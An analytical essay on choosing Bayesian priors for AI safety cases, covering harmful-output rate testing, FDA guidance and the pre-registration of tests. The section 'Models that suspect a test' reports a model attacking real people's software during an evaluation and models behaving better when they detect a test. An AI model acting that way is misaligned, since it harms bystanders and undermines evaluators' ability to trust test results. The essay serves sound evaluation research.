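Self-driving cars rely on machine learning, which makes it hard to prove their design correct. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to road tests of these cars, with one mile as a trial and a fatal accident as a failure. American drivers had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that a car does at least as well, and a flat prior on p requires one mile fewer.

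Suppose the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than a human driver. An assessor who is 90% sure in advance that they succeeded needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% confidence could come from a separate safety system that can stop the car. If that system doesn't use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The two figures show that conservative inference can require more or fewer miles than a flat prior, depending on how much confidence the assessor can justify in advance.

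After a fatal accident, the assessor also needs a floor on the fatality rate, because the least favourable prior would otherwise put the 90% at zero, which the accident rules out. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at one fatality in 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. For a limit of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, one accident then raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior on p. A floor of one in 10^12 would reduce the 3.88 billion to 2.2 billion. Because a lower floor makes the test longer, a developer has no incentive to choose an implausibly low one, unlike with a flat prior on the logarithm, where a lower floor shortens a failure-free test.

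Zhao and colleagues also consider a new version of a car whose predecessor has already driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version must drive another 19 million miles without a fatality. At 80%, it must drive 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor has stated nothing about the new version except how it compares with the old one.

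## Language-model evaluations: priors in use and harmful rates measured

Assessors of autonomous vehicles can sometimes base their prior on engineering evidence, but evaluators of language models rarely have such evidence. Two recent proposals for reporting language-model results start from a flat prior on p. Bowyer and colleagues chose the flat prior so that the test results alone would determine the error bars. They avoid informed priors because the information behind them is usually missing or unreliable and the choice of prior can be arbitrary. The second objection also applies to a flat prior, because someone has to choose the scale on which it is flat.

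### Rates drawn from the prior itself

Bowyer and colleagues tested the flat prior by simulation. They drew 100 true rates from a flat distribution between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), or 80,000 in all. They then calculated intervals by several methods and measured each method's *coverage*, the share of its intervals that contained the true rate.

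The flat prior's 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on the central limit theorem, which evaluators report most often, did worse, with 92.5% coverage at 100 trials. They also have zero width when every trial has the same outcome, so after a test with no harmful outputs they would put the harmful-output rate at exactly zero.

This is a good reason to stop using the central limit theorem for small tests, but not to prefer the flat prior over other priors. Any prior does well in a simulation that draws the true rates from it, because its 95% posterior intervals then contain the true rate 95% of the time on average. A flat prior on ln p would have done equally well with rates drawn from a flat distribution on ln p.

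The reported confidence no longer matches the share of tolerable models when the models' rates follow a different distribution from the evaluator's prior. An evaluator with a flat prior on ln p and a floor of one in a million reports 95% confidence that a model is tolerable after 59 clean trials. If models' rates were actually flat on p, only 45% of the models that passed those 59 trials would be tolerable. An evaluator with a flat prior on p reports 95% confidence after 298 clean trials. If models' rates were actually flat on ln p, with the same floor, 99.8% of the models that passed those 298 trials would be tolerable.

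Averaging over all rates also hides what happens when harm is rare, because only about one in 100 of the simulated rates is below 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the flat prior's interval from 100 trials contains it 92% of the time. If the true rate is below about one in 4,000, the interval never contains it, because the interval starts at 0.025% even when the test finds no harmful outputs. This error overstates the harm, so it doesn't weaken a safety case that uses only an upper limit.

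In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues kept the flat prior but drew the true success rates from narrower distributions, centred near 17%, 50% and 83%. They also tried fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The flat prior's intervals were then too wide in small data sets, but this problem shrank quickly with more data. If we count failures as harmful outputs, the lowest fixed harmful-output rate is 5%, five times the tolerable rate in the running example. The largest data set has 100 trials, too few for any model to pass under a flat prior on p.

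*Don't Pass@k* gives each test question its own flat prior and uses the posterior means to rank models. It proves that the ranking is always the same as a ranking by average accuracy. But the same is true of any other beta prior, as long as all the questions share it. With r successes in n trials, the posterior mean under Beta(a, b) is

(r + a) / (n + a + b),

which rises with r whatever a and b are. Good rankings therefore can't tell us whether to prefer the flat prior to the Jeffreys prior, although the two have very different pass thresholds.

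### Requests that rarely draw a harmful answer

Measured rates might show which scale to use if simulations can't. Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests and measured rates low enough to be useful for this. The requests contained no *jailbreaks*, wording designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Another model graded each answer between 0 and 1, and a grade of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For some requests, a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more attempts.

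Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, so they also developed a shortcut based on *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make refusals less likely, then sample answers from the altered model. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The total weight divided by the number of sampled answers estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. These estimates generally agreed with the direct counts and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimates far below one in 10,000 are harder to trust, because 10,000 direct samples can't confirm them.

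The direct counts are enough to compare priors. If a request's rate came from a flat prior on p, the chance of 10,000 clean answers in a row would be 1 in 10,001, so we would expect this to happen for none of the 313 requests. The table compares the shares that several priors predict with the shares measured for the five models:

| Prior on each request's rate | Predicted share with 10,000 clean answers | Model | Measured share |
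|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on p | 0.01% | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.5% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | Llama-3.1-8B | 26% |
| Flat on ln p, floor 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% | Qwen2.5-7B | 36% |
| Flat on ln p, floor 1 in a million | 29% | Phi-4 | 73% |
| Flat on ln p, floor 1 in a billion | 53% | Olmo-3-7B | 82% |

The flat prior on p is far off for all five models. The Jeffreys prior matches the share for Llama-3.2-1B, but it also predicts that half of all requests will get a harmful answer on a single attempt, and only 16.6% did for this model. A flat prior on the logarithmic scale, with a floor around one in a million, fits two of the other models much better. But to match the share for Olmo-3-7B, the floor would have to be about one in 10^24. More probably, the rates for that model aren't flat on the logarithmic scale either.

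The logarithm therefore describes differences between requests better than p does, but this doesn't justify a flat prior on ln p for the rate in the safety case, which is an average over the whole prompt pool. Averages vary much less than the rates that go into them. Suppose the rates of 313 requests are drawn independently from a flat distribution on ln p, with p between one in a million and 1. Their average then lies between about 5% and 9% in 95% of cases and is practically never below 1%. Yet using the same distribution as a prior on the average gives a 67% probability that the average is at most 1%. An evaluator needs to know how averages vary between models, and testing a single model on more requests doesn't provide that information.

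### A separate rate for every prompt

One way around the problem is to replace the single rate with a separate rate for each prompt, as Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. They give each rate an independent beta prior and use the posteriors to calculate whatever summary the evaluator cares about, such as the average rate, the rate for the worst prompt, or the number of prompts whose rates exceed some limit.

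In one experiment, GPT-4o mini received prompts for 100 kinds of harmful text, with instructions to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The model refused most of these prompts almost every time. But there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time, which means that prompt would nearly always produce the harmful text it requested.

An average rate can hide a prompt that always draws a harmful answer. If one prompt in 100 does so and the other 99 never do, p is exactly 1% and the model counts as tolerable. A safety case could limit the rate for the worst prompt instead, but this takes far more testing. With a flat prior on the rate of each of 100 prompts, the evaluator needs 753 clean answers to each prompt to be 95% confident that all the rates are at most 1%. A flat prior on the logarithm of each rate, with a floor of one in a million, reduces this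 to about 400, a smaller difference than the fivefold one for a single rate.

Independent flat priors on each prompt's rate also imply a strong prior on the average rate. With 100 prompts, they give a 95% probability, before any testing, that the average is between about 44% and 56%. The evaluator then needs about 115 clean answers to each prompt, or 11,500 in all, to be 95% confident that the average is at most 1%. With a single flat prior on the average, 298 clean answers in total would be enough. Splitting one rate into 100 therefore makes the test almost 40 times as long, although the evaluator didn't mean to express a new opinion about the model. The grouped model of Bowyer and colleagues avoids this by tying the rates to a common overall rate, and Kher and colleagues suggest a similar extension for future work.

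Kher and colleagues use different priors for different tasks. They chose the flat prior for comparing two models' answers, because they knew little about which one the judge would prefer. They chose the Jeffreys prior for refusals, because they weakly expected a model to refuse a given request almost always or almost never. Angell and colleagues' counts broadly support this judgement about how the rates vary between prompts.

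An appendix compares five priors, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1), for estimating how many of the 100 harmful prompts the model refuses more than 95% of the time. In the full data, 95 of the prompts had an observed refusal rate above 95%. With two answers per prompt, the average error of the estimate was 65 prompts larger under the worst prior than under the best. With five answers per prompt, it was 60 prompts larger.

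If the model refuses a prompt five times out of five, the flat prior gives a 26% probability that its refusal rate on that prompt is above 95%, while Beta(0.1, 0.1) gives 89%. After about 50 refusals in a row, these figures rise to 93% and over 99%. The prior mattered much less in the three other experiments, which measured preferences and the ability to complete tasks. With five answers per prompt, changing the prior made a difference of two to five prompts in sets of 15 to 80. Many of those rates were well away from 0 and 1, so a few answers were more informative. A safety case has to establish rates close to zero, where it takes much more data to outweigh the prior.

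### Learning the prior from other models

An evaluator could instead collect the harmful-output rates of earlier models, measured on the same prompts by the same grader, and use their distribution as the prior for the next model. With enough earlier models, the evaluator would not have to choose a scale on which the prior is flat, because the share of models that fall in a given range is the same whether the range is stated as a rate, as odds or as a logarithm.

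Angell and colleagues provide a small record of this kind. When they asked each request once, with the randomness in the answers switched off, the five models gave harmful answers to 16.6%, 1.6%, 1.6%, 1.0% and 0.3% of requests. If models' rates were flat on p, the chance of finding at least four out of five below 2% would be less than one in a million. The rates are spread more evenly on the logarithmic scale. We can fit a bell curve to their logarithms and use it as a prior on p:

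| Models in the record | Prior probability that p is at most 1% | Prior probability that p is at most 0.1% | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 36% | 2.7% | About 240 |
| All except Llama-3.2-1B | 53% | 0.2% | About 290 |

The record is strong evidence against a flat prior on p, but both thresholds are closer to the 298 for that prior than to the 59 for a flat prior on ln p with a floor of one in a million. The figure of 59 depended on giving half of the prior probability to rates below 0.1%, and no model in this record had a rate that low. Evidence that rates vary by factors, as they do here, is therefore not evidence for a very low floor.

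In the second row, removing the most harmful model from the record surprisingly raises the threshold. Without that model, the new one seems more likely to be tolerable before testing, but the rates in the record are also closer together. This makes rates far below 1% less plausible and a rate just above the limit harder to rule out with a clean test. The answer depends heavily on how widely rates vary, and five models are too few to establish that.

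Another reason for caution is that all five models are small and openly available, and a new model from a leading company isn't a random draw from the same population. The 0.3% rate for Olmo-3-7B comes from a single harmful answer, so a careful analysis would also allow for the uncertainty in each measured rate. The evaluator must also decide how much weight to give the record. In the simulations in *Don't Pass@k*, an earlier version's results helped when they counted as a few trials per question, but at the heaviest weight tested, 16 trials, they eventually made the ranking worse than a flat prior did. The simulated models had average success rates between 30% and 75%, so these results are of little help in choosing a weight for a rare harm.

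### Changes in wording

Even a well-measured rate applies only to the prompts used to measure it. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. The rewording often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. One original request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with that wording and 28% with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings.

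The worst of the 25 alternative wordings isn't typical, but it can account for most of a request's average harmful rate. If users chose equally among the original and the 25 alternatives, that one wording would be enough to bring the request's rate to 1.1%. An evaluator who tested only the original could easily collect a million harmless answers. In direct tests of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimated rate. The wording of the prompts can therefore matter more than the scale on which the prior is flat.

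Angell and colleagues argue that rates from a sample of queries can nevertheless predict the risk from new ones. Let F(t) be the share of queries whose rate is at most t. The probability that n new queries include at least one with a rate above t is then

1 − F(t)^n.

They estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and predicted the worst rates among the other 70% quite accurately. But they split the requests at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. The experiment therefore supports predictions about new wordings of the same requests, but not about new subjects.

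The formula also assumes that the new queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. A test set made up entirely of harmful requests doesn't resemble ordinary use. Suppose that such requests make up 1% of real prompts, and that the model gives harmful answers to 10% of them and to no other prompts. The harmful-output rate in use is then 0.1%, a hundredth of the rate in the test. The test can also underestimate the rate in use if users reword refused requests until the model complies. Angell and colleagues recognise that their fixed sets of prompts differ from real use, and suggest building a model of users to estimate how often harm occurs there. Without information about what users send, a prior learned from these test rates describes the harmful-output rate on test prompts rather than the rate in use.

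### Models that suspect a test

Even with prompts that match real use perfectly, a test could mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of testing. This difference may also be hard to catch by monitoring the model in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

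Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect what it does. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic connected internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines these audits and finds little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test.

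During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less trust, because the model might be behaving well only because of that suspicion.

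We can put a number on the loss of information. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer when it recognises a test, recognises nine tests in ten, and otherwise gives harmful answers at the rate p that real users experience. The probability of a harmful output in a trial is then p/10, and the likelihood of n clean trials is

(1 − p/10)^n.

With a flat prior on p, the pass threshold rises from 298 clean trials to 2,994. An evaluator who didn't know about the effect would stop at 298, when the probability that p is at most 1% is only about 26%. If the model recognises every test, a clean result is equally probable at every value of p, so the posterior is the same as the prior. However long the test continues, the probability that p is at most 1% then stays at 1% with a flat prior on p, and at 67% with a flat prior on ln p and a floor of one in a million.

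## Fixing the prior before the test: drug trials and AI safety cases

Suppose a developer has run 200 trials and found no harmful outputs. The safety case requires a 95% probability that the harmful-output rate is at most 1%, but it doesn't name a prior. The developer can now try several:

| Prior | Probability that p is at most 1%, before the test | After 200 clean trials | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
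| Flat on p | 1% | 86.7% | Fail |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.4% | 95.5% | Pass |
| Flat on ln p, floor 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 98.6% | Pass |
| Flat on ln p, floor 1 in a million | 67% | 99.4% | Pass |

A developer who wants to release the model can defend the Jeffreys prior because nuclear engineers use it, or a prior flat on log p because nobody knew the rate's order of magnitude. Both arguments are reasonable, but so is the case for a prior flat on p, under which the model fails. The developer can therefore determine whether the model passes by choosing the prior.

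Choosing the prior after the test can even let a model pass despite a harmful output. Suppose the developer announces a flat prior on p, runs 299 trials and gets one harmful answer. The probability that the model is tolerable is then only 80%, but it would be just over 95% under a flat prior on ln p with a floor of one in a million. If the developer may switch priors after seeing the result, a model with a harmful-output rate of exactly 1% has a 20% chance of passing instead of 5%.

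### How often bad models pass

Even without switching, the priors differ in how many bad models they let through. The table shows the chance that a model passes when the evaluator tests it for exactly as long as each prior requires and allows no harmful outputs:

| Prior | Clean trials required | True rate 2% | True rate 1% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on p | 298 | 0.2% | 5.0% | 74% |
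| Jeffreys prior | 191 | 2.1% | 14.7% | 83% |
| Flat on ln p, floor 1 in 10,000 | 105 | 12.0% | 34.8% | 90% |
| Flat on ln p, floor 1 in a million | 59 | 30.4% | 55.3% | 94% |

A model at exactly 1% is just tolerable, but one slightly above the limit has almost the same chance of passing. Under the most lenient of these priors, such a model is more likely to pass than to fail, even though the reported confidence would be 95%.

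An evaluator who chose the prior to express ignorance has no evidence that most models are far from the limit. Most may be, and someone who favours the logarithmic scale could argue that these figures would then matter little.

### What the FDA asks of drug companies

Regulators of medicines face the same problem when companies use Bayesian statistics to show that a drug works. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains what the agency wants to see before such a trial begins. FDA asked for comments by 13 March 2026, and *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader, still called it a draft on 5 June. Even the final version won't bind companies or the agency. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and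 Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the guidance as permitting Bayesian methods but also saying that companies have to justify their priors and check in advance how the trial would perform.

The guidance recommends that companies specify and justify the full details of the prior in the trial's protocol. They should also state what counts as success, usually in the form

Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required probability. The pass rule in the running example has the same form, with a 1% limit on p and a required probability of 95%. If a company may stop the trial early, it should state a criterion for each point at which it could stop.

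How a company should choose c depends on what its prior represents. If the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, the FDA allows the company to interpret the posterior directly. A 98% probability that the drug works then leaves a 2% probability that it doesn't, and the agency can judge whether that is small enough. The company can also choose c by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. In a safety case, 95% would be the right requirement if releasing an intolerable model were 19 times as bad as holding back a tolerable one.

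The guidance suggests that *calibration* may be useful for priors that express a lack of information. The company sets c so that an ineffective drug would rarely succeed, typically in no more than 2.5% of trials. If the language model's test is calibrated so that a model at 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing, every prior requires the same 299 clean trials, because that number depends only on the chance of passing. The required posterior probability now varies with the prior, from about 95.1% for a flat prior on p to 99.8% for a flat prior on ln p with a floor of one in a million. These percentages are settings that produce the right error rate and can no longer be read as probabilities that the model is tolerable.

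The FDA's distinction is useful for safety cases. An evaluator who chose a flat prior because they lacked information has little basis for interpreting the resulting 95% directly. A direct interpretation should rest on evidence for the prior, such as the record of earlier models.

### Scales, simulations and sensitivity

In its draft guidance, FDA also says that no single way of expressing a lack of information is universally preferred, and warns that a prior meant to be uninformative on one scale can imply something unintended on another. It therefore asks companies to document the scale on which they state the prior (the *parameterisation*) and any priors this implies for other quantities of interest. If developers of language models did the same, a reviewer would see, for example, that a flat prior on the rate per 100-prompt conversation gives a 63% probability that the model is tolerable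 before any testing.

Companies should also measure how strongly the prior influences the result. The guidance lists two common measures, the estimate based on the prior alone and the *effective sample size*, which is the number of patients whose data would carry as much information as the prior. Neither would give much warning about Beta(0.01, 0.01), which has the same mean as the flat prior on p and an effective sample size of only 0.02. Yet with that prior, the model passes after a single clean trial. For rare harms, an evaluator should report the prior probability that the model is tolerable and the number of clean trials needed to pass it.

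Simulations reveal more. FDA distinguishes the *analysis prior*, which the company uses to analyse the data, from a *design prior*, from which a simulation draws the true values. If the two differ, the simulation shows what happens when the analysis prior is wrong. For clean tests of a language model we can calculate the answer exactly. The table shows what share of the models that pass are tolerable:

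| Analysis prior and clean trials required | Rates flat on p | Rates follow Jeffreys prior | Rates flat on ln p, floor 1 in 10,000 | Rates flat on ln p, floor 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on p, 298 | 95.0% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Jeffreys prior, 191 | 85.5% | 95.0% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Flat on ln p, floor 1 in 10,000, 105 | 65.5% | 85.4% | 95.0% | 97.7% |
| Flat on ln p, floor 1 in a million, 59 | 45.3% | 72.5% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

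Requiring 298 clean trials ensures that at least 95% of the models that pass are tolerable under all four distributions in the table, whereas requiring 59 ensures this only under the most optimistic one. This favours the flat prior on p as a rule for passing models, but only against these alternatives. If rates were flat on p², only 80% of the models that passed 298 clean trials would be tolerable.

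The guidance also describes *Bayesian power*, the probability of success averaged over a prior. With a flat prior on p, the probability of 298 clean trials in a row is 1/299, or about 0.3%. With a flat prior on ln p and a floor of one in a million, the probability of passing the corresponding test of 59 trials is 66%. Developers who pay for a long test presumably expect a reasonable chance of passing it, so few of them can believe the flat prior on p, though they can still adopt it as a strict convention.

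Finally, FDA wants companies to plan *sensitivity analyses*, which repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors, and to report the results. The main analysis still uses the prior the company has already fixed. If our developer had followed this procedure, its report on the 200 clean trials would have included all four probabilities, but only the one from the declared prior would have determined whether the model met its criterion.

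FDA statistician James Travis says in the agency's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that companies should also decide in advance how to judge each source of evidence from earlier trials, and shouldn't leave out results that cast doubt on the drug. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could commit to a prior based on earlier models but include only the safest ones.

### Confidence in an AI safety case

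AI safety cases have no comparable procedure. Barrett and colleagues tried out the Assurance 2.0 method on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The method assigns a probability to each claim that rests directly on evidence and to each *side-claim*, an assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, such as that a test resembled real conditions. If the parts are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the confidence in the whole argument. In their example, three claims had probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and doubts about the side-claims lowered the overall confidence to 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up all the doubts, gave a confidence of zero.

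Those probabilities were only for illustration. To produce real ones, Barrett and colleagues propose a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies give estimates, see a summary of the others' answers, and revise their estimates, stopping when they roughly agree or after five rounds. Other people can repeat this procedure, which makes it harder for a developer to pick a convenient number. The panel's estimates could still be wrong, though, just as a prior fixed in advance could still be unreasonable.

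Under the product method, the developer could state as a side-claim that the prior is reasonable, and reviewers could challenge it like any other assumption. If reviewers are 99% confident in that side-claim, the posterior probability has to reach about 96%, since 0.99 × 0.96 is about 0.95, and a flat prior on p requires 319 clean trials instead of 298. If their confidence in the prior is below 95%, no number of clean trials is enough. This calculation is crude, because a model may be safe even if the prior was unreasonable, but it shows how doubt about the scale can limit the confidence that a test provides.

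Assurance 2.0 also compares the probability of a claim before and after the evidence, because a high final probability may only reflect a high starting one. One of its measures is the difference between the two. After 200 clean trials, the difference is 86 percentage points for a flat prior on p and 33 for a flat prior on ln p with a floor of one in a million. For a flat prior on 1/p with the same floor, it is less than 0.01 points, which shows that the model would pass under this prior without a test. But this comparison can't rank the other priors, since a claim that starts with a very low probability can gain a lot and still end below 95%.

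Developers are still working out what a safety case should contain. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It also said it was working on a framework to codify its practices. Rules about priors would fit in that kind of framework, or in the guidelines on confidence that Barrett and colleagues recommend.

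### Four possible rules

A regulator could require the developer to commit to one prior before the test. This stops the developer from switching priors after seeing the results, but not from choosing a lenient one at the start. A developer who commits to a flat prior on ln p with a floor of one in a million still has a 55% chance of passing a model whose harmful-output rate is exactly 1%. The regulator would therefore have to set the prior, by a convention like the one Jeffreys had in mind, or approve the developer's reasons for choosing it.

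The commitment also has to cover the test. A developer who has already run 200 clean trials in private can commit to the Jeffreys prior knowing that the model will pass. And a developer who repeats the 298-trial test ten times and reports only the best result has a 40% chance of passing a model whose harmful-output rate is exactly 1%. To prevent this, the developer has to register the prior, the prompts and the number of trials before the first trial, and report every trial.

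Requiring a pass under every prior in a declared set gives the developer less room to choose a lenient one. With the four priors above, a clean test needs 298 trials. The flat prior on p is the strictest of the four whether or not the test finds harmful outputs, so this rule is equivalent to committing to that prior alone. Adding a flat prior on p² would raise the requirement to 471 trials, and adding one on p¹⁰ would raise it to 1,558, so people who disagree about the scale would still disagree about which priors belong in the set.

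The FDA's remarks on *sceptical priors* suggest one way to settle this. These priors make large benefits less plausible, and a company might use one if trials of closely related drugs have failed. Similarly, a regulator could add the flat prior on p², which has the same effect as counting one harmful output before the test begins, if the developer's previous models had performed worse than expected. The regulator would then have a reason based on evidence rather than a general wish for caution.

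A less rigid rule is to report the result under every declared prior and let a reviewer decide. The reviewer can then use knowledge that no formula includes, and nobody has to treat one scale as correct. But the reviewer would be choosing a prior after seeing the results, perhaps under pressure to approve the release. Counting the priors under which the model passes wouldn't help, because a developer can easily add more lenient ones to the list. A more useful report would show which priors lead to a pass and which to a fail. After 200 clean trials, for instance, the model passes with a flat prior on the square root of p and fails with one on p. The report should also give the number of trials and harmful outputs, so that reviewers can apply their own priors.

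The classical bound uses no prior. It requires 299 clean trials, which a model above the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing, whichever scale is used. A bound without a prior can also show that a model is unsafe. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes an algorithm that concentrates on the continuations most likely to become harmful, and uses it to obtain lower bounds on the probability of harm for a given prompt, even when that probability is extremely small. If such a bound exceeds the rate a safety case allows for that prompt, the model fails without any argument about priors.

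However, the classical bound limits a different probability from the one in the safety case. FDA notes that in classical statistics the probability of a false positive is the chance that an ineffective drug succeeds, while in Bayesian statistics it is the chance that a successful drug is ineffective. A safety case could use the classical bound as its pass rule, but it should then describe the 5% as the test's error rate and not claim 95% confidence in the model.

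### Does the date of a prior matter?

A Bayesian might object that a prior expresses a belief, and that writing it down earlier doesn't make it more accurate. If an evaluator really considered every factor-of-ten range of the harmful-output rate equally probable before the test, Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether or not anyone recorded that belief. Kass and Wasserman explain that subjectivists, who treat probability as personal belief, don't think a prior needs special justification.

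This is right about an evaluator reasoning alone, but a safety case has to persuade other people, who can't check what the developer believed before the test. If they suspect that the developer would have cited any prior that passed the model, they can conclude from a reported "95%" only that at least one available prior passed it. Declaring the prior before the test removes that suspicion. The declaration matters less to reviewers who have their own priors, because they need only the numbers of trials and harmful outputs.

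Fixing a prior before the test does not make it a better prior. A developer could commit years in advance to a flat prior on 1/p, with a floor of one in a million for p, and the model would still pass without a test. Commitment can also force an evaluator to keep a bad prior. An evaluator who had committed to Atwood's constrained prior with a mean of 0.1% would have to pass a model that gave one harmful answer in 50, twice the tolerable rate, because the posterior probability that the model's rate is tolerable would still be 98.8%.

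The FDA calls this *prior-data conflict* and asks companies to simulate it before the trial. One remedy it describes is to mix an informed prior with an uninformed one, using weights fixed in advance. If the evaluator gives Atwood's prior a weight of 80% and a flat prior on p the other 20%, the same result gives a probability of about 90% that the model is tolerable, and the model fails. One harmful answer in 50 is about twice as probable under Atwood's prior as under the flat one, so the result raises the weight of Atwood's prior to about 90%. The model still fails because the flat prior, which has the other 10%, gives only a 9% probability that the model is tolerable.

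New information may also appear between the declaration and the test, such as another company's results for a similar model. The evaluator should be free to revise the prior in response, provided they explain the change in the safety case and also report the result under the original prior.

### A test length on which the priors agree

Fixing a single scale is unnecessary if every declared prior leads to the same verdict. When a test finds no harmful outputs, the four priors in the opening table disagree only from 59 to 297 trials. Shorter tests fail under all four, and longer ones pass. If the test finds one harmful output, the priors disagree from 299 to 471 trials.

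An evaluator can use these gaps when planning the test. Under the logarithmic prior with the lowest floor, a test with one harmful output needs 299 trials, one more than a clean test needs under the flat prior on p. If the evaluator plans exactly 298 trials, all four priors pass a clean test and all four fail a test with any harmful outputs. The same reasoning gives longer tests that allow a few harmful outputs:

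| Planned trials | Harmful outputs allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 298 | 0 | 5.0% | 22% | 74% |
| 472 | 1 | 5.0% | 32% | 92% |
| 627 | 2 | 5.0% | 39% | 97% |

The longer tests are more likely to pass a model whose harmful-output rate is below the limit, without being more likely to pass one whose rate is at the limit. A developer who is confident of a low rate therefore has a reason to pay for more trials instead of arguing for a more lenient prior.

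A safety case must therefore fix its pass rule, including the number of trials, before testing, but it doesn't have to choose one scale from this set. The evaluator can't extend the test after a harmful output without losing the agreement. With one harmful output in 299 trials, the developer from the start of this section could again find a prior under which the model passes.

The agreement also depends on which priors the evaluator declared. After 298 trials with no harmful answers, someone with a flat prior on p² would still fail the model. Someone with a flat prior on 1/p, and a floor of one in a million on p, would pass it even if one of the 298 answers were harmful.
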